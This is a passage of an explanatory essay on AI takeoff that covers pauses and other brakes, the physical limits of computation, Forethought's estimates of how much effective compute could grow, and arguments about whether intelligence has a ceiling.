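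Opposition to AI can slow takeoff without any such policy. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress still depends on more chips, cancelled data centres make takeoff longer, whether or not anyone intended that.

A pause holds back more progress if it comes after AI has sped up research. A three-month halt holds back three months of progress at the old pace of research, but two and a half years' worth if AI has made research ten times as fast. Required approvals also take up a larger share of the total time as the work between them speeds up. In Luuk's digital simulation, adding ten steps that needed authorisation cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the regular one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because that agent had been wasting so little time on anything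 else.

A pause works only if it covers everyone near the frontier and the activities that drive AI progress. A company that stops training large models but lets its AI keep looking for better algorithms may resume with a backlog of improvements and quickly make up the lost time. If only one company stops, its competitors can continue, and takeoff happens elsewhere a little later. Because these problems are political rather than technical, a pause is the hardest brake to predict. It is also the only one people could apply in response to what they see during takeoff.

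### Which brakes could stop takeoff?

Steps that take a fixed time, such as training runs, sea shipments and approvals, lengthen takeoff, but AI still improves with each round of development. These delays are stronger evidence against a takeoff of days than against one of a few years.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop software progress from accelerating on its own. Takeoff would then continue only as fast as companies could buy chips, and might last years or decades instead of months. It would stop only if the supply of chips also stopped growing, perhaps because the next increase would cost more than the economy could afford, and the remaining software improvements ran out before AI reached superintelligence.

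Tasks that AI can't yet do mostly delay the start of takeoff. Human-level AI can, by definition, do virtually all cognitive work, so if a large part of the research still needs people, takeoff hasn't begun. Missing data is more serious, because if some abilities can only be learned from experience that nobody can collect, AI could pass human level in many fields and never become superintelligent. A ban could have the same result if every country able to build such systems enforced it for as long as building them remained possible.

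## How far above human level do the physical limits of computation lie?

Physical limits will eventually stop AI progress if a ban or a shortage of data doesn't stop it first. Every computer uses energy and takes time to change from one state to another, and physicists have calculated absolute limits on both that apply to any design. Those limits are so remote that we can learn little from them about what anyone could build, so forecasters also estimate effective limits, the levels that very good engineering might approach. The effective limits matter more for how far AI can advance, but nobody can derive them from physics alone.

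### Landauer's limit

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation in a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this is true only of operations that lose information. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who knows the output can work out the input, and the operation doesn't have to give off any heat. AND outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the computer no longer holds the information about which pair. That information can't vanish, so it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

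The least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit is

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). At room temperature, about 300 kelvins,

E = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

One joule can therefore erase at most 1 ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) bits, or a little over 3 × 10²⁰. A computer at 3 kelvins could erase a hundred times as many bits per joule. On Earth this wouldn't help, because even a perfect refrigerator would use at least as much energy to pump the heat out as the low temperature saved.

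### Bremermann's limit and Lloyd's laptop

Landauer's limit applies to energy, not speed. Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a limit on speed in 1962, which *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) describes as the maximum rate of computation in an isolated physical system. In quantum mechanics, a system with more energy can change state faster, and a mass m contains an energy of mc². Bremermann's limit is that energy divided by Planck's constant, h:

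mc² ÷ h ≈ 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, noted that others had criticised Bremermann's reasoning for misreading the uncertainty principle. Lloyd started instead from a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. It states that a system with average energy E needs a time of at least h ÷ 4E to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. The maximum speed is therefore

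4mc² ÷ h ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for one kilogram

This is four times Bremermann's figure. The limit does not depend on the computer's design. If engineers divide the same energy among ten times as many logic gates, each gate runs a tenth as fast and the total rate stays the same.

Lloyd called this machine the "ultimate laptop" and explained why it is unlikely ever to be built. Almost all of an ordinary computer's energy is in the mass of its particles. To use all of that energy, the laptop would have to convert its matter into radiation, and its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion, at more than half a billion degrees. It would also have to correct its errors, and erasing an error produces heat. Even with one error in ten billion operations, the laptop would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts of power, slightly more than the sun's entire output.

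Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit in each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If it erased one bit per operation at room temperature, it would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, well over a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Heat would therefore limit any computer that erases bits as it works long before it reached the maximum speed that physics allows.

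| Computer | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain, 20 watts (rough estimate) | 10¹⁵ |
| Nvidia H100 chip, 700 watts | 10¹⁵ |
| 700 watts at Landauer's limit, one erasure per operation | 2 × 10²³ |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10⁴⁰ |
| One kilogram at Bremermann's limit | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop, one kilogram | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |

Each operation in the first two rows is a calculation with whole numbers or fractions, which takes many of the bit-level operations in the other rows. Correcting for this would widen the gaps by a few orders of magnitude, which hardly matters when the largest gap is 35 orders of magnitude.

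Lloyd pointed out that small quantum computers already flip single bits as fast as physics allows for the energy they use to do it. But no known technology could use all the energy in a kilogram of matter for computing and still control it.

### Better chips

In a rough research note for Forethought, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much effective compute could grow if regulation and other human constraints didn't interfere. They consider growth from better chips, more chips and better software. These gains multiply, so the total growth in orders of magnitude is the sum of the three.

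These limits concern how many operations a chip can do per joule, but energy is a small part of the cost of computing today. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that an H100 that cost $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chips became very cheap to make and energy did not, the supply of energy would determine how much computing the world could do.

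To turn Landauer's limit into operations per joule, one has to know how many bits an operation erases. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, so it loses eight bits. Davidson and colleagues allow about two more for intermediate steps, which makes ten:

3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule

They estimate that today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. The physical limit is 3 million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which they round down to 6 in their totals.

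Present chip technology would reach its limit much sooner. Almost all processors today use CMOS, a way of building circuits from silicon transistors that store and release electric charge. In work for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. They assume that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so an operation on 16-bit numbers needs 16 times as much energy and the limit falls to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. That figure is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, giving a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

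The CMOS limit is about four orders of magnitude short of Landauer's for several reasons. A transistor that held a bit with the minimum energy would lose it to random heat, so Ho and colleagues expect reliable ones to need 10 to 100 times as much. Each operation also switches many transistors, at least 30 and perhaps 3,000. Moving data takes still more energy. Fetching one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), over thirty times the energy of an entire 16-bit operation. Smaller transistors don't solve this, because the charge needed to fill a centimetre of wire at a given voltage has stayed about the same since 2007. Lower voltages would help a great deal, but Ho and colleagues doubt that practical chips could run below about 0.1 volts, compared with 0.7 today.

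The efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would reach the CMOS limit in about 21 years and the Landauer-based limit in about 58. AIs that design chips might reach these limits much sooner.

Forethought's figure of 6.5 orders of magnitude is optimistic for chips that erase bits, because it allows no margin for reliability. If each erasure uses 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, as Ho and colleagues expect for transistors, efficiency can improve by only 4.5 to 5.5 orders of magnitude. The brain provides little evidence that even this is achievable. At 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, only about five times as many as the chips in Forethought's estimate.

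### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit doesn't apply to a computer that never erases information. Ordinary logic gates such as AND lose information, but a circuit can get the same result from gates that don't. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two. The gate also keeps the first two inputs, so the circuit could run backwards and recover its starting state.

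The computer, however, accumulates intermediate results and eventually has to clear its memory. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how it can do this without erasing anything. The computer performs the calculation, keeping every intermediate result, and copies the answer to a separate place. It then runs the calculation in reverse, which returns the rest of its memory to the original state. This method takes about twice as many steps and needs a good deal of extra memory.

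The hardware also has to recover the energy it puts into each operation instead of turning it into heat. Lloyd compares this to borrowing energy from a battery, putting it into a logic gate and returning it afterwards. Engineers have built electronic circuits that recover some of the energy and give off considerably less heat. But they save energy by charging and discharging gradually, so each chip works more slowly and more chips are needed to do the same work in the same time.

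A reversible computer would still use some energy because it must erase each error it corrects, so the limit depends on how often it makes errors. If it erased one bit in every thousand operations, instead of ten bits in each operation, it could do 10,000 times as many operations per joule. That would add four orders of magnitude to Forethought's estimate for chips. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their CMOS limit because such designs would require a substantially different kind of chip, and Davidson and colleagues mention them only as a reason the ceiling might be higher.

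### More chips

Forethought limits the number of chips by the energy available to run them. In early 2025 data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10–20% of that, so AI used roughly 0.1–0.3% of the total. Davidson and colleagues think that share could rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%. They also estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Together,

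100 × 3,000 = 300,000

or a little over five orders of magnitude.

The factor of 3,000 is generous. The world economy uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and 3,000 times that is about two-thirds of all the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface, including the oceans. Solar panels that covered all the land, leaving no room for farms or forests, and turned a fifth of the light into electricity would supply only about a tenth as much. But a tenfold error removes only one order of magnitude, so a world that stopped well short of covering the continents would still have room for three or four orders of magnitude.

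Collectors surrounding the sun could gather at least a billion times as much energy as collectors on Earth, because Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. This adds nine orders of magnitude and brings the total for production to 14.

But chips spread around the sun would not form a single fast computer. A signal takes more than 16 minutes to cross Earth's orbit at the speed of light, and an H100 performs about 10¹⁸ operations in that time. Lloyd points out that larger computers have to work more in parallel, because messages take longer to cross them. The last nine orders of magnitude could run an enormous number of separate AI systems or experiments, but they would be much less useful for training one system whose parts constantly exchange data.

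### Better software

The limits for chips and energy start from physical quantities. No comparable law sets the least computing power that an AI system needs to learn something, so Forethought starts from the human brain, the most efficient general learner we know of. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, then over 30 years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds, it performs

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

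A person uses roughly 10²⁴ computing operations in learning to be a skilled adult. Davidson and colleagues compare this with a future GPT-6, which they assume would take 10²⁹ operations to train. This assumes that GPT-6's training compute would exceed GPT-4's by the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. If such a system were about as capable as a person, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient than a human lifetime of learning. Software efficiency could then improve by five orders of magnitude just by matching the brain's.

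The brain is probably not the best possible learner either. Davidson and colleagues suggest several ways to improve on it, and a similar list in Davidson and Houlden's later work puts numbers on some of them:

- The brain is very large for the amount of experience it gets. A smaller network with more experience could learn as much from less computation.
- People spend little of their time on focused study, and a system that studied constantly might gain a factor of 3 to 10 or more.
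- Better learning material might add a factor of 3 to 300.
- Evolution found the brain's learning methods by blind search and had to build them out of living cells. A better learning algorithm might add a factor of 3 to 30.
- People have to coordinate through language, while AI systems might share what they learn more directly.
- Some people learn far more than others with much the same kind of brain, so the typical brain is unlikely to be near a limit.

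Davidson guesses that these total 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. Adding the five needed to match the brain gives a range of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. The estimate covers only training efficiency, so improvements in how a finished system uses its computing power would raise it somewhat.

### The totals

| Sources of growth | Orders of magnitude added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | 13 |
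| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 19 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 24 |
| More chips, with the whole output of the sun | 9 | 33 |

A month later, in March 2025, Hadshar and colleagues lowered the software figure to 12 orders of magnitude, with five to match the brain and seven beyond it. Their totals are 12, 18, 23 and 32 orders of magnitude. They translate the full range into 8 to 11 jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if effective compute keeps adding ability as it has in recent years.

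The totals only approximate the distance above human level. The software figure starts at human level if 10²⁹ operations is what it first takes to train a human-level system. The other figures start from the chips and electricity use of early 2025, so every tenfold increase in efficiency or energy use before takeoff begins leaves one order of magnitude less for afterwards.

### A check against Anthropic's figures

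The assumed training run of 10²⁹ operations looks much too large for today's leading models. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these set new performance records. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power the company used, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and many of the models used considerably less (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

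A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses 100 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, so the distance to the brain is two orders of magnitude instead of five. If the guesses about improving on the brain stay the same, the software range becomes 6 to 14, with a midpoint of 10. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes of training run.

| Training run, in operations | Distance to the brain | Software | With better chips | With Earth's energy | With the sun's energy |
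|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ (Forethought's assumption) | 5 | 13 | 19 | 24 | 33 |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 3 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 31 |
| 10²⁶ (Anthropic's upper figure for most models) | 2 | 10 | 16 | 21 | 30 |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 9 | 15 | 20 | 29 |

We can't simply replace Forethought's totals with those in the third row, because Anthropic's statement covers *most* of its models, and the most capable ones may be the exceptions. A commenter replying to backslashN thinks that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable probably used more, perhaps about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the model whose training Anthropic postponed to January 2027 might use 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's guesses, and the commenter has guessed too high before.

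The comparison also requires a system that learns as much as a person does. The Claude models of 2026 contain far more knowledge than any individual has, but they still can't do all the cognitive work of a skilled human. If the first human-level system needs 10²⁸ operations, that will be four orders of magnitude more than the brain needs, regardless of how many today's models use.

A smaller distance would not mean a lower limit either. Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms, which brings AI closer to the same software limit. Developers would have achieved three of the thirteen orders of magnitude earlier than Forethought expected. That would still leave less room for improvement during takeoff, because those gains would have come before AI reached human level.

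### Is the range too narrow?

Replacing 10²⁹ with 10²⁶ changes the software figure by three orders of magnitude. Guesses about how far software could improve on the brain span eight orders of magnitude, and critics think even this range is too narrow. Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses a slightly narrower range, from 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. One reader asked why a better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times and not 300 or 3 million, since Landauer's limit and other known physical limits barely constrain the gain.

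Davidson agreed that this item was especially ungrounded. It came from asking various people how learning could become more efficient than in the brain and how much each improvement might add, and then asking others to review the guesses. Davidson also accepted that the real uncertainty is far wider than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would make a very dramatic explosion more likely. The critic still worried that readers would take so much formal modelling as a sign that evidence had settled the numbers. Another reader added up the high guesses and got 14 orders of magnitude instead of 12. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the simulation's figure of 10.

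Davidson still defended the general size of the estimate, arguing that ten orders of magnitude is more than many technologies have gained in their whole history, and that Epoch AI had not found efficiency gains in AI training much larger than two orders of magnitude. The reader who corrected the sum replied that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas these gains would have to come on top of the brain's efficiency.

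The same reader also pointed out that Epoch AI had measured the fall in computing power needed to reach a *fixed* level of ability. That fall must stop eventually, but the ability developers can get from a fixed amount of computing power might rise much further. Davidson conceded that this weakened the argument against a larger range.

If software could train a human-level system 12 orders of magnitude more efficiently than the brain learns, training would take only 10¹² operations, which an H100 performs in a thousandth of a second. That is enough to train a network with a billion parameters on fewer than 200 tokens of text, which could not produce a skilled adult's mind. Gains of this size are conceivable only for systems far above human level, which today's software could match only with vastly more computing power. The upper half of Forethought's software range therefore depends on such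 systems being possible.

The lower end needs no such assumption. Suppose software starts two orders of magnitude short of the brain and can surpass it by only four, chips never get beyond CMOS, and AI's share of electricity rises a hundredfold while the world's energy supply stays the same. This leaves 10 orders of magnitude, with 6 from software, 2 from chips and 2 from energy. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that is ten years of progress at the same pace. If superintelligence is also about ten years of progress above human level, AI would reach it just as physical limits stopped further growth, which is close to what Chen expects. But software, chips and energy would all have to stop near the bottom of their ranges.

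## Could intelligence level off before those limits?

Chen could be right even if software, chips and energy all had plenty of room left. Physical limits apply to computation, and more computation doesn't always make a system more capable. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a computer can check all 255,168 possible games in a fraction of a second and then never lose. Another twenty orders of magnitude of effective compute would not improve its play. Intelligence in general may also have a ceiling, and nobody can calculate where it is from physical limits such as the sun's energy output or the heat a chip produces.

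### Six kinds of ceiling

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop AI from becoming more capable. The table gives an example of each, though most of the examples are not Ord's.

| Ceiling | Example |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Against someone who plays rock, paper, scissors at random, even a perfect player wins only a third of the games |
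| Resources | The solar system has one star, out of some 200 billion in the galaxy |
| Type of hardware | CMOS chips may never become much more than 200 times as efficient as today's |
| Type of algorithm | Methods for multiplying matrices stalled for decades, although better ones existed |
| Training data | Surgeons know by feel how tightly to pull a stitch, and few of them could write it down |
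| Earlier stalls | An AI system improves at everything a computer can score, but never learns which other ideas are worth trying |

Engineers can invent new kinds of chips and algorithms, and companies can collect more data, so only the limits of intelligence itself would apply whatever anyone built. Expanding beyond the solar system would add resources very slowly. A civilisation spreading outwards at a constant speed would have eight times as much space after 1,000 years as after 500, which is three doublings in 500 years. Effective compute has recently doubled about every three months.

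An intelligence explosion could stop far below the limits of intelligence itself, and two explosions that began with different AI systems might end at different levels. Ord notes that people sometimes assume an explosion would stop only at those limits, and so picture the result as omniscient or perfectly rational.

### Do gains carry over from one system to the next?

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined how progress in AI could stall early. He restated Good's argument as a series of premises, so that critics would have to choose which one to reject. The argument goes from human-level AI to AI smarter than any person, then to superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

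The last step assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, AI would level off only 21% above its makers, however many generations there are and even if far more intelligent systems were possible.

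Chalmers sorts the ways the argument could fail into three groups. *Structural* obstacles would keep each system from being much smarter than its designer. People might already be close to the greatest possible intelligence, they might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish as in the example. With a *correlation* obstacle, AI would keep improving at designing AI but not at much else that people care about. The gap in 2026 between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgement could turn out to be such an obstacle. *Manifestation* obstacles, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to proceed, would keep capable designers from building successors.

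Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" only for manifestation obstacles, such as a worldwide ban, and concludes that superintelligence will come unless a defeater prevents it. A ban would therefore be consistent with his argument, but rapidly diminishing returns would refute it. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but answered that small differences in design ability can have large effects. For example, Turing's brain was not very different from an average person's, yet he helped invent the computer. This example is suggestive, but it only compares humans, and returns could still diminish far above human intelligence.

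The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites diminishing returns from hardware as evidence that growth in intelligence could slow. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. However, these results show what a program gains from better hardware, not what a smarter designer can achieve. A linear gain can also be large, since each fixed rise in a chess rating multiplies the odds of winning.

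In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers was a little disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on the proportionality thesis, because the argument may largely depend on it. He also describes a teacher's parody of the argument. If people could train a "superteacher" who taught better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. One likely flaw in the parody is that pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. AI designers can redesign the learning system itself, so their improvements should go further, though the gains could still shrink eventually.

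### Is faster thinking greater intelligence?

A system that runs a thousand times as fast may reach the same conclusions, only sooner. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, separates speed from intelligence by comparing an agent that speeds up along with its surroundings to one that speeds up alone. If both speed up equally, the same events happen in less time. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve. But it also receives less new information relative to how much it thinks, and there may be a limit to what any agent can do with limited information. Adding more agents of the same kind doesn't make any of them smarter, although a larger society may invent more.

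Claude's recent work on Fermat's Last Theorem was largely a feat of speed. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, but they expected to need years to translate it into a form that a computer could check. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents finished the job in 11 days, proving 30,300 theorems along the way. Such speed is valuable to a company in a race, but if AI only became faster, it could work out only what people could work out themselves given enough time.

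Hutter also asks whether intelligence has an upper bound. With Shane Legg, he had earlier defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it as

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum covers every environment a computer could in principle simulate. V is how well the agent can expect to do in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. Simpler environments count for more, and adding ten bits to K divides an environment's weight by about a thousand. No agent can score more than 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so real systems can only approach it.

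Intelligence defined in this way has a ceiling, but it could be far above human level. Hutter adds that near that ceiling, a tiny difference in score might still decide who wins. For example, someone with a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 equal bets.

### Are humans near the top?

Hutter doubted that people are already close to the best possible at achieving goals, but could not rule it out. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott, one of the commentators, had argued that the least intelligence that can create a civilisation is unlikely to be the most that is possible.

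Board games provide a direct test. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and today's chess programs are so much stronger that a champion has practically no chance against them. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016. A year later, its successor AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee 100 games to 0. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years without coming close to the best possible play.

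Chess may also show what a ceiling looks like. Perfect play exists, because a player could in theory examine every continuation to the end of the game. When the strongest programs play each other from the normal starting position, nearly every game is a draw, so organisers of computer tournaments start them from unbalanced positions. This suggests that the programs, which are already much better than the best humans, are nearing perfect play and have little room left to improve.

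Mathematics is a much larger field, and AI's results there in 2026 are stronger evidence. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the conjecture since 1859, so what they could prove unaided was not the limit of what could be proved.

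The proof doesn't show how far above people AI can rise, or even that Claude is better at mathematics than people, since it worked with them on the proof. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof, so an AI system can try many ideas and easily discard the wrong ones. Games have the same advantage, with fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice. Results in mathematics and games are therefore not good evidence about fields where feedback is slow or ambiguous, such as diplomacy. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes it as unreadable to humans. The ability to find a proof may level off at a different point from the ability to explain why it works.

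### What no amount of intelligence removes

Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner might face prediction problems it could not solve. The weather is the standard example, because it is chaotic: small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is worthless. Suppose that the average error in temperature doubles every two days, and that a forecast is useless once the error reaches 6.4 °C. Then

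days of useful forecast = 2 × log₂(6.4 ÷ starting error)

| Starting error | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 12 days |
| 0.05 °C | 14 days |
| 0.0002 °C | 30 days |
| 10⁻²¹ °C | 145 days |

Each extra day of forecast requires data 1.4 times as precise, so 30 extra days require data 33,000 times as precise. The data in the last row are twenty orders of magnitude more precise than those in the first, and the forecast still covers less than five months. No thermometer could measure air that precisely, because the random motion of molecules makes the air's temperature fluctuate by far more than that. The formula also overestimates how far ahead forecasts can reach, since very small disturbances in the real atmosphere grow faster than large ones. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the data, but could not recover information that nobody had collected.

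Other problems are hard even with perfect information. If adding one item to a problem doubles the work, twenty orders of magnitude more computing power allows only 66 more items. Often a cleverer method avoids most of that work, and nobody knows whether one exists. For multiplying matrices, a basic operation in AI, OpenAI released a proof in November 2026 of how far cleverness can go. The schoolbook method needs about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and columns. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes OpenAI's proof that the best possible exponent is 9/4, and that every method needs at least

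½ × n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions

OpenAI formalised the exponent for computer checking, but not this exact bound. With a million rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes 10¹⁸ multiplications, and the bound is 1.6 × 10¹³. If the bound holds, a superintelligence could beat the schoolbook method by a factor of up to about 63,000 on this count, but never by a million. (The result doesn't change practical computing, where memory and the size of the matrices also matter.)

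Some facts can be discovered only by experiment. If 1,000 explanations fit the existing evidence equally well, thought alone cannot identify the right one. A yes-or-no experiment can at best halve the number of candidates, so even a perfect reasoner needs about ten experiments. Testing the explanations one at a time would take about 500 on average, so the perfect reasoner is about 50 times as efficient but still has to wait for ten results.

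An AI system could be far from omniscient and still much more capable than any person. It could design buildings that survive storms without being able to predict a storm five months ahead, and people would have the same trouble with chaos and hard problems. In the reply, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if its algorithms were hardly better than a human brain's, Chalmers thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. The actual project also had to enrich uranium and produce plutonium, which nobody could do in a second, but a being that could do only the theoretical work that quickly would still be superintelligent in many fields.

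### The approach to a ceiling

In an invented example of how the four phases of the explosion that Ord expects might fit together, the ceiling is a million times the capability at which AI starts to take over the research.

| Phase | What drives progress | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | 12 months |
| 1 | AI takes over, and each round of improvement gets shorter | Falls to 6, 3, 1.5 and then 1 month |
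| 2 | AI does everything, and rounds can't get any shorter | 1 month |
| 3 | Room for improvement runs out | Rises without limit |

Capability reaches half the ceiling about 27 months after phase 1 begins, and 99% of it about seven months later. At the human pace of phase 0, the same increase would take about 20 years. Phase 2 could be even faster. Hadshar and colleagues estimate that the theoretical maximum speed of progress is about 100 times the recent pace, which would double effective training compute about once a day.

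The numbers for phase 3 come from the logistic equation that Ord uses as an example:

dA/dt = kA − kA² ÷ K

Here K is the ceiling on capability A. The second term is negligible while A is small and cancels the first when A reaches K. Progress could slow because possible improvements run out, or because the system becomes harder to manage as it grows larger and more complicated. Growing complexity could stop progress well before AI reached the best possible design.

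Software could level off first, because its feedback loop is the fastest. Hadshar and colleagues estimate that training a new model takes about three months, getting improved chips into production takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. Software may therefore run out of room to improve while the other two loops are just getting started. In their "bumpy" scenario, software improves very quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows. Later, AI-designed chips and automated factories start a second, more gradual acceleration.

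Hadshar and colleagues estimate that, barring human obstacles such as regulation, there is about a 50% chance that better software alone can keep progress accelerating and avoid an early plateau. The chance rises to about 75% with better chip designs, and to about 90% with automated chip production. Hutter was more sceptical, and thought an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even if algorithms improved.

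Suppose software stops improving but chips keep adding half an order of magnitude a year, about what they have contributed recently. The 11 orders of magnitude that Hadshar and colleagues allow for chip technology and Earth-based production would then take 22 years, or less if AI sped up the work. Whether capability also kept rising would depend on why software had stalled. More chips would help if researchers lacked computing power for experiments, but would do little if they lacked data.

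### Why early data can't reveal the height

On a logistic curve, growth slows noticeably only when most of the climb is over.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with no ceiling | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 1% | 99% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 80% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |

Two equally capable AI systems can improve at almost the same rate even if one has a far higher ceiling. Suppose both would double in capability every month if there were no ceiling. If one has reached 1% of its ceiling and the other's ceiling is a thousand times higher, their doubling times differ by about seven hours. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect that difference. If forecasters could recognise a slowdown once the growth rate had fallen by a fifth, they would see it only 2.3 doublings before the ceiling.

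Even that much warning depends on growth following the logistic equation. If the slowdown were instead proportional to the fourth power of capability, growth would still be at 94% of its full rate halfway to the ceiling. Forecasters don't know which equation applies, so they can't calculate the ceiling from the early part of the curve.

A pause in progress is also weak evidence of a ceiling, because one method can stop producing improvements shortly before somebody finds a better one. The best known exponent for matrix multiplication was still about 2.37 in 2024, after decades of increasingly refined methods, and fell to 2.25 in October 2026. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, though the attempt had led to a different result about the same mathematics. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* commented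 that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself, but Alpöge and Claude had a proof three months later.

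## How does the answer to one question change the others?

Ana's late, short takeoff and Boris's early, long one are both possible, but each needs particular causes. The date, the duration and the ceiling all depend on how hard AI is to improve and how many chips companies can use, so evidence about one can change what we should expect of the others.

### Help from weaker AI

A gradual takeoff may reach every level of capability earlier than a sudden one, because weaker AI helps with the research. Christiano expects somebody to build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds AGI itself, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to work out. In a gradual takeoff, people would also spend more time living with AI that is powerful but still below human level.

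A toy model in Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy makes the effect easy to calculate. Let x be the share of the distance to human level that remains, counted from the point where AI starts to help. Without any help, research moves at a speed of 1 and covers the distance in one unit of time. With help, it moves at a speed of 1/x, so it goes twice as fast when half the distance remains and four times as fast when a quarter remains. The time needed is then

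∫ x dx, taken from 0 to 1 = ½

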